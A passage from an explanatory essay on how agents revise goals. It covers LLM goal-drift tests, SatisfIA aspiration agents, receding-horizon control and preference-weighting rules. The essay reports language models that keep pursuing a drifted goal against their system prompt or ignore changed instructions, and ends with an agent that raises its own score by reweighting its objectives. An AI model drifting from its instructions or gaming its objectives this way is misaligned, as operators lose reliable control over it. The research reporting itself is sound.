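They then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters. The system prompt still gave profit as the goal, but the history showed the agent pursuing something else. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift and made it worse. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. Every model took over the same GPT-4o mini run, so another history might have produced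 a different ranking.

Drift also depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, Menon and colleagues told the agents to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and applied pressure to treat the sickest first. Of the models that took over from GPT-4o mini in this test, only Qwen3 drifted notably. The choices were simpler than in the stock market setting, which may explain the lower drift, but Menon and colleagues say the models' own values may also have played a part. Most people would welcome some drift from an instruction to favor insured patients, so a low drift score is not clearly a good result here.

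To find out why a model would copy behaviour that contradicts its instructions, Arike and colleagues first tested whether the length of the history was to blame. They replaced part of the history with a single piece of text, repeated many times, and drift was much lower than with a real history in nearly every case. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, and drift rose with the number of such replies. They conclude that models increasingly imitate the patterns in their context, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. The random strings are also an imperfect test, because an agent that copies gibberish cannot place an order and so gets the maximum drift score without having taken up a rival goal.

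### Do they follow a change of instructions?

An agent can also look steadfast because it imitates its own earlier choices. In the pressure tests, the right choice is the same in the last quarter as in the first, so an agent that only repeats itself gets a perfect score. Arike and colleagues therefore added a test in which the agent has to change course. The system prompt makes low emissions the main goal but tells the agent to pursue profits first, for example until the fund passes $5 billion. The agent has to notice when this happens, then buy low-emission stocks and sell high-emission ones.

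Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never counted as drift in 240 runs, including some with a temporary phase of 64 quarters. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of only 16 quarters. All the models were more likely to keep the wrong stocks than to buy more of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku's purchases, for example, were almost all correct when there was no added pressure, but it left more of its old holdings unsold after longer temporary phases.

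The theorem on clean removal does not cover this failure. Cancelling a goal changes the agent's objective but does not undo what the agent already did for that goal. A portfolio is a fluent, so it persists until someone sells it. An agent that drops a goal may therefore need a new goal of undoing its earlier work.

Menon and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models, with low emissions as the temporary goal and profit as the final one. Most models recognised the switch, though Qwen3 and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trouble acting on it. When each model took over from GPT-4o mini ten quarters after a 32-quarter temporary phase ended, only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift within ten more quarters. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but kept the old holdings.

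Some of this may be misunderstanding. In a separate comparison under pressure, GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the model already held. But the prompt in the switching test did state this, so Menon and colleagues count the unsold stocks as drift.

In the switching test, the system prompt includes both phases from the start, so the agent's instructions never change. Menon and colleagues' goal reversal test changes them partway through. A model pursues profit for 15 quarters, and then the experimenters edit the system prompt to call for low emissions, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it could reason first. The standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 consistently kept maximising profit. Menon and colleagues could not tell whether these two had missed the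 new instruction or deliberately followed the old pattern.

Both of them had shown almost no drift under pressure. An operator who saw only that result would have thought they reliably followed their instructions, when they may only have been sticking to their own past behaviour. Shapiro and colleagues' 2005 agent would also fail this test if it were simply asked to adopt the opposite goal, because it refuses any request that conflicts with a goal it has until that goal is cancelled.

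Menon and colleagues also tested which instruction takes precedence when the system prompt calls for profit and a user message directly after it calls for low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently followed the user. The diary program has the same problem with its owner, and Shapiro and Brewka's priority order would settle it by ranking the sources of the instructions.

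A model with a clear ranking of instructions may still drift. Qwen3 was second only to the GPT models at following the system prompt, but it was among the worst at recovering from an inherited history. The Gemini models ignored the system prompt when a user contradicted it, but followed it at once when the prompt itself changed.

### Do they keep up with users?

Users often move from one request to another within a conversation. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) simulates this with 315 customer-service tasks in banking, retail and air travel. Each simulated user has an ordered list of goals, such as proving their identity, reviewing transactions and then disputing a charge. The user moves to the next goal after a helpful answer, after four turns on the same goal, or when the agent asks whether there is anything else.

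Rana and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are all old models now. They counted an agent as recovered from a goal shift if it acknowledged the new goal and did not transfer the user to a human. On the new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of shifts, Claude from 79.2% and Gemini from 48.6%. Gemini often continued with the old plan for several turns.

An agent can acknowledge a goal without achieving it. On those airline tasks, Claude had a higher overall task score (69.9%) than GPT-4o (59.5%), despite its lower recovery rate. The score gives partial credit for communication, correct actions and compliance with policy. Many of the shifts are also easy cases for a theory of goal change, because the user has finished with one goal before raising the next and the agent has nothing to undo.

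In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupt agents in the middle of a task. They take 165 tasks on simulated websites, including a shop, a forum and a map, and split each request into an opening message and a later one. The later message adds a requirement, corrects a mistake or withdraws a detail. It arrives after the agent has taken 60% as many actions as it took when given only the opening message. The agent has to adopt a goal after an addition, drop one after a withdrawal, and do both after a correction.

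Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the six models. When a second message added a requirement, it completed 55% of tasks, compared with 13% when it never received that message. Mistral Large 3 did worst, at 22% and 8%. Most of the improvement came within about ten actions of the interruption. Corrections were the clearest test, because agents almost always failed without them, while Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded more than half the time when it received them. Withdrawals were a weaker test of whether agents can drop a goal, since agents often reached the right answer without being told to drop anything.

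These percentages reflect more than the ability to revise a goal. The comparison runs received only the opening message, so an agent that failed after an interruption might have failed to adapt, or might have been unable to do the task even with the full request from the start. Interruptions rarely did harm, and for each model, an added requirement turned a success into a failure in at most five of the 165 tasks.

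Zou and colleagues also sent up to three interruptions per task, each with information the agent needed. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 5% with no interruptions to 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 21.2% with two to 20.6% with three. The researchers interpret this drop as later updates interfering with earlier ones, but it amounts to a single task.

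Few of these users have changed their minds, despite the paper's title. Zou and colleagues wrote the messages so that together they mean the same as the original request. The user wanted the same thing throughout but described it badly at first, so the agent faces a change of estimate. The goal reversal test comes closer to a change of standard, because the new instruction reverses the ranking of outcomes.

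An agent can form a correct new estimate and still fail if it doesn't revise its earlier work. In one of Zou and colleagues' tasks, a user asks how much longer it takes to walk than to drive to Carnegie Mellon University. After the agent has calculated a route, the user adds that the journey starts from Randyland. In the failed run, the agent leaves the old starting point in the form and reports the difference for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it changes the starting point and recalculates the route before answering.

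## How can a target be revised at every step and still be met at the end?

In the tests on language models, somebody else changed the agent's goal. An agent can also revise its own target after each step, following a rule that still produces the intended final result. For example, an agent shopping for apples may have to raise its target when it reaches the market, to make up for the trips on which it would have arrived too late.

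SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, developed such a rule. The project studies AI agents that do not maximise an objective. Its members worry that any objective function will leave out something important, and that an agent maximising it may take extreme actions, so they specify goals as constraints, which they call aspirations. In the simplest case, a quantity such as a stock of apples changes at each step, and the agent has to make the expected sum of these changes equal a given number.

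An agent can miss this kind of target by getting too much as well as too little. An agent told to get at least ten apples could still collect as many as possible. *Aspiration-Based Q-Learning* (2023), a report on the project's first experiments, cites Stuart Armstrong's remark that such an agent could meet its goal by turning itself into a maximiser. An agent that has to average exactly ten apples would miss its goal if it did this.

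### The apple trip

In SatisfIA's example, an agent at home has a target of 2.5 apples. It can stay at home, walk to the market, or take public transport. Walking always gets it there. Public transport gets it there in time with probability 2/3, and otherwise the agent comes home with nothing. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples each.

The agent first works backwards from the end of the day to find the lowest and highest average totals still possible from each state and after each action. These are the ends of the feasibility interval for that state or action. At the market, the interval runs from 3 to 6. For public transport, it runs from 2/3 × 3 = 2 to 2/3 × 6 = 4. From home, any average between 0 and 6 is possible.

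The agent then gives each action its own target, which is the number in the action's interval closest to the current target of 2.5.

| Action | Feasibility interval | Target for the action |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 |
| Public transport | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 only | 0 |

Next, the agent picks two actions, one with a target of at most 2.5 and one with a target of at least 2.5, and chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average target 2.5. If the two are staying and walking, it walks with probability 5/6, because 5/6 × 3 = 2.5. If the two are staying and public transport, it always takes public transport, because that target is already 2.5.

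After acting, the agent rescales its target. On public transport, 2.5 lies a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so the new target lies a quarter of the way along the interval of whichever state the agent reaches. At the market, the interval runs from 3 to 6, so the target becomes 3 + 1/4 × 3 = 3.75. If the agent misses the market, the only possible total is 0, so the target becomes 0. The average of the new targets is still 2/3 × 3.75 + 1/3 × 0 = 2.5.

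The agent cannot buy 3.75 apples, so it buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise. It comes home with no apples a third of the time, three apples half the time and six apples a sixth of the time. The guarantee covers only the average of 2.5 apples, which no single trip can produce. That may be good enough for a recurring errand. SatisfIA's members imagine a household that eats 21 apples a week and likes to keep five in reserve. It sets each week's target at 26 minus its current stock, so a bad week raises the next target.

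If the agent had kept its target of 2.5 at the market, it would have bought one pack every time, since three apples is the closest it can get. Its average would have been only 2. Raising the target to 3.75 changes the means to serve the same end. Like the writer's requirement of one expected meal, this end depends on what might have happened as well as on what did, so the agent at the market has to buy extra because it might not have got there.

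### Why the average comes out right

Under SatisfIA's theorem, the expected total equals the starting target, whichever under-achieving and over-achieving actions the agent picks along the way, if three conditions hold. The agent's model must give the correct probability of each next state, the starting target must lie in the feasibility interval of the starting state, and the problem must be finite and without cycles, so that the agent never returns to a state it has left.

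To see why, write L and H for the lower and upper ends of a feasibility interval, and E for a target. The rescaling rule is

λ = [E(s, a) − L(s, a)] / [H(s, a) − L(s, a)]

E(s′) = L(s′) + λ × [H(s′) − L(s′)]

where s is the state, a the action and s′ the next state. Since λ is between 0 and 1, the new target is always feasible. (If the interval is a single point, any λ will do.)

The proof works backwards from the end of the problem, where the target and the only possible further total are both 0. Suppose that the agent meets its target, on average, from every state that could come next. If δ is the change in the quantity during the present step, the average total after action a is the average of δ + E(s′) over the possible next states. By definition, L(s, a) is the average of δ + L(s′), and H(s, a) is the average of δ + H(s′). Because λ is the same for every s′, the average of δ + E(s′)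 is L(s, a) + λ × [H(s, a) − L(s, a)], which is E(s, a). So the agent meets the target for its action. It also meets the target for its state, because it chose the probabilities of the two actions to make their targets average to E(s). Repeating this argument for each earlier step shows that the agent meets its target, on average, from the start.

Each condition matters. If public transport really reached the market only half the time, the agent would average 0.5 × 3.75 = 1.875 apples. No rule could average seven apples when the agent can buy at most six. And if the agent could go home and set out again indefinitely, the proof would have no last step to start from. SatisfIA's members expect the theorem to extend to problems with cycles, provided the averages exist.

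A more obvious rule is to subtract from the target whatever the agent has just received. In a problem without chance, this gives the same result as rescaling, but *Aspiration-Based Q-Learning* shows how it can fail when outcomes depend on chance. An agent has a target of 10, and its first action brings either 15 or 1, with equal probability. If it gets 15, the new target is −5, which it cannot meet, so it finishes with 15. If it gets 1, the new target is 9, which it meets, so it finishes with 10. The average is 12.5. To average 10, the agent would have had to finish with 5 in the second case, to offset an excess that occurs only in the first.

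Aiming for a fixed fraction of the feasible range at every step does not work either. In another of the report's examples, an agent that aims for a fraction λ at every step averages a total of 20λ². Aiming halfway gives an average of 5, although the midpoint between the smallest and largest possible totals is 10.

### Variance and extreme actions

There is a much simpler way to hit an average. The agent could decide at the start, by a suitable lottery, either to maximise the total throughout or to minimise it throughout. SatisfIA's members point out that an agent asked to restore the pre-industrial climate might then choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with a perfect average temperature. Three ways of averaging 2.5 apples show how far the results can spread:

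| Method | Possible results | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise or minimise throughout | 6 apples (5/12), 0 apples (7/12) | 8.75 |
| Take public transport, then rescale | 6 apples (1/6), 3 apples (1/2), 0 apples (1/3) | 4.25 |
| Walk or stay, then rescale | 3 apples (5/6), 0 apples (1/6) | 1.25 |

The last two rows differ because they use different pairs of candidate actions. To reduce the variance, SatisfIA's members suggest favouring actions whose targets are close to the current one. In the apple example this increases the variance, because it selects public transport, whose target matches exactly, over the mixture of walking and staying, which has less than a third of the variance. The criterion covers only the next step, so it leaves out the risk of missing the market. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) gives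 a recursive formula for the variance of the whole remaining course of events, which would identify the better choice.

The project also proposes replacing the exact target with an interval. A policy that hits an average exactly has to be rather special, and special policies may be dangerous. If 2 to 3 apples were acceptable, the agent could walk to the market and buy one pack every time, with no variance. SatisfIA's first algorithm for intervals would not always do this, because it balances the midpoints of the actions' intervals. But it does guarantee that the average will fall within the starting interval if no action's target interval is wider than the current state's.

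Many policies can meet an aspiration, and the project's aim is for agents to use this freedom to act safely. This is difficult even in a toy problem. Suppose an agent has a week to come home with fourteen apples, and can harvest or eat up to six a day. Under a criterion that keeps the agent's targets away from the ends of their feasibility intervals, it harvests six apples on each of the first two days and two on the third, then rests. Under another that keeps each day's change in the stock small, it harvests nothing for four days, two apples on the fifth, and six on each of the last two. Both criteria are meant to prevent extreme actions, but both lead the agent to harvest the maximum on two days.

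SatisfIA's members think the problem is that these criteria cover only the next step. Dima and colleagues propose some that cover more steps. One is disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to cause disorder. Another measures how far the agent departs from a default policy, for example one learned from watching people. They recommend that the agent choose actions at random, with safer actions more likely, rather than strictly minimise any of these measures, because a safety criterion can be as badly specified as any other objective.

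The algorithm also extends to several quantities at once. For example, an instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most one euro each becomes a set of acceptable combinations of apples, oranges and money. The agent shifts and shrinks this set at each step to keep it feasible. Computing the exact feasible region would be hard, so the agent uses a simpler region inside it, whose corners are the results of a few reference policies. With two quantities, this simpler region can be a triangle. The expected totals still fall within the original set as long as that set overlaps the simpler region.

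### Does it work in practice?

The evidence is thin. *Aspiration-Based Q-Learning* reports experiments in which agents without a model of the world had to learn from experience which totals were feasible. The results were promising in repeated choices between slot machines but weaker in a boat race on a grid and in an empty room. Early in training, agents underestimated what they could collect, so they took the most rewarding actions and overshot their targets. Later they learned to avoid rewards towards the end of each run.

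Simple subtraction did better than rescaling in these tests, although only rescaling comes with a guarantee. An ordinary maximising agent can succeed with poor estimates as long as it ranks the best action first, and an agent that subtracts can often correct an overshoot later. Rescaling needs accurate estimates, and these agents' estimates seem not to have been accurate enough. After a million training steps instead of 100,000, rescaling matched subtraction in the slot machines and the boat race, which supports this explanation.

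Because of these difficulties, the project switched to agents that plan with a known model. Dima and colleagues measured how much computation it takes to find the reference policies, and they describe their learning results as preliminary. The SatisfIA website lists simulations in small grid worlds among the project's activities, but no published test seems to show that these agents behave more safely than maximisers.

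### A subgoal that moves with the robot

Revising a number at every step does not always mean revising what the agent wants. HIRO, a method that Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, trains two policies together. A higher-level policy sets a subgoal at regular intervals, and a lower-level policy moves the joints of a simulated four-legged robot to reach it. The subgoal is a desired change in the robot's position and posture, so it has to shrink as the robot makes progress. If s is the old position, g the old subgoal and s′ the new position, the next subgoal is

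g′ = s + g − s′.

Suppose the robot is at 2 metres and its subgoal is to advance 5 metres. After it reaches 4 metres, the subgoal is 2 + 5 − 4 = 3. If it slips back to 1 metre instead, the subgoal is 6. The destination is 7 metres in every case. In Abel and Ho's terms, the goal changes form at each step but keeps the same meaning.

This is the same subtraction rule, and it works as intended here because the lower-level policy is supposed to reach a particular place rather than meet an average. The rule does not ensure that the place is reachable. If a wall is in the way, the subgoal keeps pointing through it until the higher-level policy sets a new subgoal.

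The higher-level policy makes the real revisions. In one task, a movable block stands between the robot and its target. If the robot heads straight for the target, it pushes the block into its own path, so it must first go around to the left and push the block aside. In another task, it must push a block into a chasm and cross over it. After up to ten million training steps, HIRO succeeded 92% of the time in the first task and 66% in the second. It also reached the end of a maze 99% of the time, whereas a single policy without subgoals made almost no progress on any of these tasks. These are good results, but no theorem guarantees them as one does in the apple example.

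HIRO also revises past subgoals. As the lower-level policy learns, it responds differently to the same subgoal, so old records become misleading. Nachum and colleagues therefore replace each recorded subgoal with whichever of ten candidates makes the recorded movements most likely under the current policy. This helped most in the two tasks with blocks. *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (2026) keeps the rule for moving the subgoal but can also evaluate the subgoal the agent originally chose. It accounts for how much time remains before the higher-level policy chooses again.

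### Planning over a moving window

Engineers often have a controller plan only a short way ahead, carry out the first part of the plan, and then plan again from its new state. They call this receding-horizon control or model predictive control. Replanning corrects for errors and surprises, but each new plan also ends later than the last.

The agent that put off its harvest still collected fourteen apples because its week had a fixed end. Suppose instead that it made a new seven-day plan every morning. Each plan would have it harvest nothing on the first day and collect fourteen apples by the seventh. The agent would carry out only the first day of each plan, so it would never pick an apple, even though every plan would reach the goal.

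In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) describe this failure in controllers trained to reach a goal at the end of their plans, and call it horizon-reset procrastination. They instead train the controller to reach each goal as soon as a recorded example did and to stay there for the rest of the plan. In a task of pushing a T-shaped object into place, their controller succeeded 94% of the time when it replanned after every block of actions and 88% when it replanned after every five blocks. A standard search-based planner succeeded 34% of the time when it replanned after every block and 90% when it replanned after every five. Postponement would explain why more frequent replanning hurt the standard planner so much, though the comparison does not rule out other causes.

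The harvesting agent needs a similar change. Suppose it loses a point each evening for every apple it still lacks. It then loses 74 points if it waits four days before harvesting two, six and six apples, but only 10 if it harvests six, six and two starting on the first day. With this penalty the agent gets its apples, but it also returns to the large early harvests that SatisfIA's criteria were meant to avoid.

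More generally, suppose that every plan must end at the goal, and that each step spent away from the goal adds a penalty. After taking one step, the agent can always follow the rest of its old plan and then stay at the goal without further penalty. The total penalty of its best new plan is therefore lower than that of the old one by at least the penalty for the step just taken. Since this total cannot fall below zero, the agent cannot go on incurring penalties for ever.

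If the goal is too far away for any single plan to reach, the designer can instead require each new plan to end closer to the goal than the last one did. *Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Control for Finite Deterministic Systems* (2012) does this with a terminal constraint.

Another common remedy is a terminal cost, an estimate of what will remain to be done when the plan ends. The cyclist with a flat tyre, three kilometres from the café, could see no benefit in a fifteen-minute repair when looking only ten minutes ahead. Here the terminal cost is the shortest time still needed after those ten minutes. If the cyclist spends them on the repair, 5 minutes of repair and 12 of riding remain, for a total of 27 minutes. If the cyclist spends them pushing the bike, about 2.2 kilometres remain, and the quickest way to finish is to repair the tyre then and ride, for a total of nearly 34 minutes. The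 cyclist should therefore start the repair now.

To reach the target, the agent needs a good enough estimate of the cost that remains after each plan ends, called the terminal cost. *Stochastic receding horizon control of nonlinear stochastic systems with probabilistic state constraints* (2012) gives a standard condition for reaching the target: from every state, some action must reduce the terminal cost by more than the running cost it incurs. *Optimization Based Solutions for Control and State Estimation in Non-holonomic Mobile Robots* (2018) explains that, in practice, such estimates are usually accurate only near the target. Designers therefore either require each plan to end near the target or omit terminal conditions and use a long enough planning window.

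A longer window does not always help. *Model Predictive Control of Non-Holonomic Vehicles* (2022) examines vehicles that cannot move sideways, such as a robot with two driven wheels. With the usual quadratic costs, which square each deviation from the target, there can be starting points, whatever the window length, from which the only optimal plan is not to move. The robot then makes the same plan at every step and never moves.

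Suppose the robot is one centimetre to the side of its target. It can correct this by turning 0.1 radians, driving ten centimetres, turning back and reversing. If we measure in metres, radians and seconds, weight all deviations and control effort equally, and allow one second for each of the four movements, the manoeuvre incurs a penalty of about 0.07. Standing still for ten seconds incurs only 10 × 0.01² = 0.001. Standing still incurs the larger penalty only when the window is longer than about 700 seconds, and even then a robot close enough to its target would stay put.

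Terminal conditions are hard to design for such vehicles because the usual method starts from a linear approximation in which the robot cannot correct a sideways error. Krendelsberger, Krauspenhaar and colleagues (2026), in *Model Predictive Control*, instead give a systematic way to choose the running costs. Near the target, these costs penalise sideways errors, which take a whole manoeuvre to correct, more heavily than errors the vehicle can correct directly. In the example, we can raise the forward position, the heading and the control effort to the fourth power while still squaring the sideways error. The manoeuvre then has a total cost of about 0.0008, compared with 0.001 for standing still, so the robot moves.

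## How can an agent work out what matters most now?

Krendelsberger and colleagues could choose their vehicle's running costs in advance because they knew how it moves. In many problems, nobody knows beforehand which option is best or how much weight each objective should get, so the agent has to revise its scores or weights as evidence comes in. Researchers have used the profit each option would have earned, the accuracy of people's forecasts, and the agent's own recent returns as evidence. Using recent returns is risky because an agent can appear to do well by giving more weight to whatever is already going well.

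### Scoring options by what they would have earned

The economist Leigh Tesfatsion (1976), in *"Bayes' Theorem" for Utility*, proposed a rule for someone who faces the same decision again and again but finds it hard to say how likely the possible events are. Each option has a score. After each event, the decision maker adds the utility that the option would have earned:

new score(θ) = old score(θ) + u(ω, θ)

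Here θ is an option and ω is the event that has just happened. The rule updates every option, including those the decision maker did not choose.

Tesfatsion's example is a shop that orders perishable stock without knowing the demand. Suppose the shop can order one, two or three units a day, buys each for 1, sells each for 3, and throws away what is left. Each order size starts with a score of 0. Two customers come on the first day and three on the second.

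| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit with demand of 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Score after the first day | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Profit with demand of 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Score after the second day | 4 | 8 | 9 |

After the first day the best order is two units, and after the second it is three.

The starting scores can reflect what the owner already expects. An owner who expected only one customer a day would start with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the profits at that level of demand. After the same two days the totals would be 6, 9 and 9, so ordering two and ordering three would be tied. One more day with three customers would put ordering three ahead.

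The title of the 1976 paper refers to Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis. Tesfatsion's rule adds instead of multiplying, but exponentials turn sums into products. If we raise e to the power of each score and rescale the results to add up to 1, the three orders get 0.005, 0.27 and 0.73 after the second day. These numbers are not probabilities, since counting the profits in smaller units would change them, though not which order comes first.

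Tesfatsion calls the list of scores an updated objective function, and it fits the definition of a fluent objective, although the owner's goal of profit never changes. The updates only revise the estimate of which order will bring the most profit. Unusually, the owner can make these updates without working out how likely each level of demand is.

The shortcut often loses little. In *A Dual Approach to Bayesian Inference and Adaptive Control*, Tesfatsion (1982) averages the scores instead of adding them, which leaves the ranking unchanged. If the events are independent and their probabilities stay the same, each average approaches the option's true expected utility, and the starting scores stop mattering.

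The 1982 paper also compares the rule with a full Bayesian calculation for an investor who can stake money on a venture that either doubles the stake or loses it. The investor wants to maximise the expected logarithm of their final wealth. If the chance of success, p, is above one half, the best stake is a fraction 2p − 1 of their money. Suppose the investor starts with an estimate of 0.5 for p, then sees three successes and one failure. The averaging rule gives p = (3 + 0.5)/5 = 0.7 and a stake of 40%. A Bayesian who starts by treating every value of p as equally likely would estimate p at 4/6 and stake 33%. With more observations, the two stakes converge.

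### When the shortcut fails

Tesfatsion recommends the rule when the same options are available each time, switching between them costs almost nothing, and the choice of option does not affect the events. If the choice does affect the events, the decision maker may switch back and forth forever.

To see how, suppose that scarcity attracts customers, so that demand is always 4 minus the order, and that the shop breaks ties in favour of the smaller order. On the first day it orders one unit, three customers come, and the scores become 2, 4 and 6. On each of the next two days it orders three units and one customer comes, which adds 2, 1 and 0 to the scores. All the scores are now 6, so the cycle repeats. The shop earns 2, 0 and 0 over each three-day cycle, although ordering two units every day would earn 4 a day, because it scores the large order using demand that only a small order produces.

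The shop must also be able to observe the event itself. In the original example, it orders two units on the second day and sells out. An owner who looked only at sales would record a demand of 2 instead of 3. The scores would become 4, 8 and 6, and the shop would keep ordering two units.

Occasionally ordering three would reveal the missing customers, but the rule doesn't count this as a benefit. As Tesfatsion explains, an agent following the rule chooses as though it will make no further observations. This saves a great deal of computation, but it ignores what the agent might learn from an experiment over a long horizon.

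The plain sum treats old and new events alike. In *Criterion Filtering*, a later summary of this research, Tesfatsion states the underlying maxim as choosing what would have earned the highest average utility over "similar" past periods. A shop whose demand varies with the season could therefore ignore the winter's sales when ordering for the summer. The 1982 paper allows for this by giving each past event its own weight, and suggests choosing among weighting schemes by how well each would have predicted the utilities received. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) uses a related idea to train language models on preferences that drift, giving older data exponentially less weight.

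### Shifting weight to the better forecaster

An agent that serves two people, unlike a shop that wants only profit, has conflicting ends and needs to decide how much weight to give each person. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties who jointly acquire a machine but have different utility functions and beliefs about the world. They want its policy to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other. Each party judges this by the beliefs they hold when they agree on the policy.

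Critch proves that the machine must then multiply each party's weight by the probability that the party gave to what the machine has observed:

new weight of party j ∝ old weight of party j × Pⱼ(o)

where o is the observation and the sign ∝ means that we rescale the weights to add up to 1. When estimating how good an action is for each party, the machine also has to use that party's own beliefs.

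The proof is short. Suppose the machine can choose between policies by lottery at the start. Every Pareto optimal policy then maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some pair of starting weights, where E₁[U₁] is the first party's expected utility by their own beliefs. That expectation is an average over everything the machine might observe, using the party's own probabilities. The part of the total that depends on what the machine does after observing o is therefore

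w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o].

The probabilities have become part of the weights.

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice gives rain a probability of 0.8 while Bob gives it 0.2. If it rains, the products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and dividing each by their sum gives new weights of 0.8 and 0.2. With the same forecasts the next day, rain would raise Alice's weight to about 0.94, and a dry day would return both weights to 0.5.

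Critch illustrates the effect with a robot that divides a cake. Each person values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. With equal weights, the robot would split the cake. After the rain, it gives Alice the whole cake, because that scores 0.8 × 30 = 24 and splitting scores 20. In dry weather, it would have given the cake to Bob. Before seeing the weather, each of them expects 0.8 × 30 = 24, so both prefer this arrangement to a guaranteed 20. In the paper's version, they disagree about what colour the cake will appear to the robot, each with 90% confidence, and each expects 27. Critch proves that no fixed weights can do this well for both of them.

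Neither the weather nor the colour affects what a piece of cake is worth. Alice and Bob have in effect made a bet, which the robot settles. If they held the same beliefs, they would have nothing to bet on, and the weights would never change. A well-known theorem by the economist John Harsanyi covers this special case. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) also generalises the theorem to sequences of decisions.

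The rule changes the machine's interim priorities but not the agreement, so it is also a fixed objective in another form. Alice's accurate forecast only triggers terms that she and Bob both accepted, and does not make her wishes morally more important. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) note that the benefits depend on the parties' willingness to uphold the contract after its bets are settled. After the rain, Bob gets no cake, so he has a reason to want a new agreement.

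Over a long horizon, small differences in forecasting can shift almost all the control to one party. Suppose Alice forecasts rain with a probability of 0.6 every day and Bob with 0.5, and it rains on 219 days of the year. Alice's weight is then about 1,550 times Bob's. Bob could limit the loss by improving his forecasts as he observes the weather. But if he ever assigns zero probability to something that then happens, his weight falls to zero permanently. Both outcomes are Pareto optimal by the parties' initial beliefs, but people who expect to make mistakes might reasonably want a limit on how far the weights can move.

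Pareto optimality also does not determine the starting weights, so even a machine that serves only Alice satisfies it. Critch lists other gaps. The theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, but in practice one may have information that the other would want. The parties may also have reasons to misreport their beliefs or exaggerate their stakes.

Critch suggests that something similar could happen within one person. The cyclist might be torn between two outlooks: in one, people usually keep their promises and friendship deserves sacrifices; in the other, people are unreliable and one's own time comes first. If the friend arrives on time, that supports the first outlook's account of how people behave, and the rule gives its values more weight too. Punctuality is not evidence that friendship deserves sacrifices, though the change might feel like discovering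 the answer to a moral question. Critch acknowledges that mixing "is" and "ought" in this way often counts as a mistake.

### Inferring weights from the agent's own returns

In Critch's theorem, the starting weights come from an agreement. *Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that receives a separate reward for each of several objectives but isn't told how to weigh them. The paper's method, Dynamic Preference Inference, treats the right weights as a hidden quantity that varies with circumstances.

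At each step, a neural network reads the last few observations and produces a belief about the weights, in the form of a bell curve whose samples the program converts into positive numbers that add up to 1. The agent draws eight candidate sets of weights from this belief. For each candidate, it predicts what it would achieve on every objective if it acted on those weights, and then scores the predictions by the same weights. It adopts the candidate with the highest score:

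ω̂ = the candidate ωᵢ with the highest ωᵢ · V(s, ωᵢ)

V(s, ωᵢ) is the list of predicted returns from state s, and the dot means to multiply each return by its weight and add the results. The agent then acts on ω̂, and training adjusts the belief and the behaviour.

Cao and colleagues motivate this with a person queuing for food who wants to be fair but also to avoid running out of energy. Early on, the weight on fairness is 0.8 and the person waits. The weight falls to 0.5 as the deadline approaches, then to 0.3, when the person finds a justification for cutting in. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but a small example shows how the selection rule can produce such a change.

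Suppose that waiting brings 10 points for fairness, and cutting in brings 4 for fairness and 10 for energy. At first, waiting also brings 5 points for energy because food will arrive in good time, but later it brings no energy points.

| Weights on fairness and energy | Best action | Early score | Late score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | Wait | 8 + 1 = 9 | 8 + 0 = 8 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | Cut in | 1.2 + 7 = 8.2 | 1.2 + 7 = 8.2 |

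The agent adopts the first set of weights early on and the second set later, when it cuts in.

### Can an agent stop caring about what it is failing at?

Late in the wait, cutting in is still the worse action under the agent's original weights, scoring 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2 against 8 for waiting. The agent cuts in because it has switched to weights that are easier to satisfy. Any agent that can choose the weights by which it scores itself can raise its score either by doing better at what it values or by giving more weight to what it already does well.

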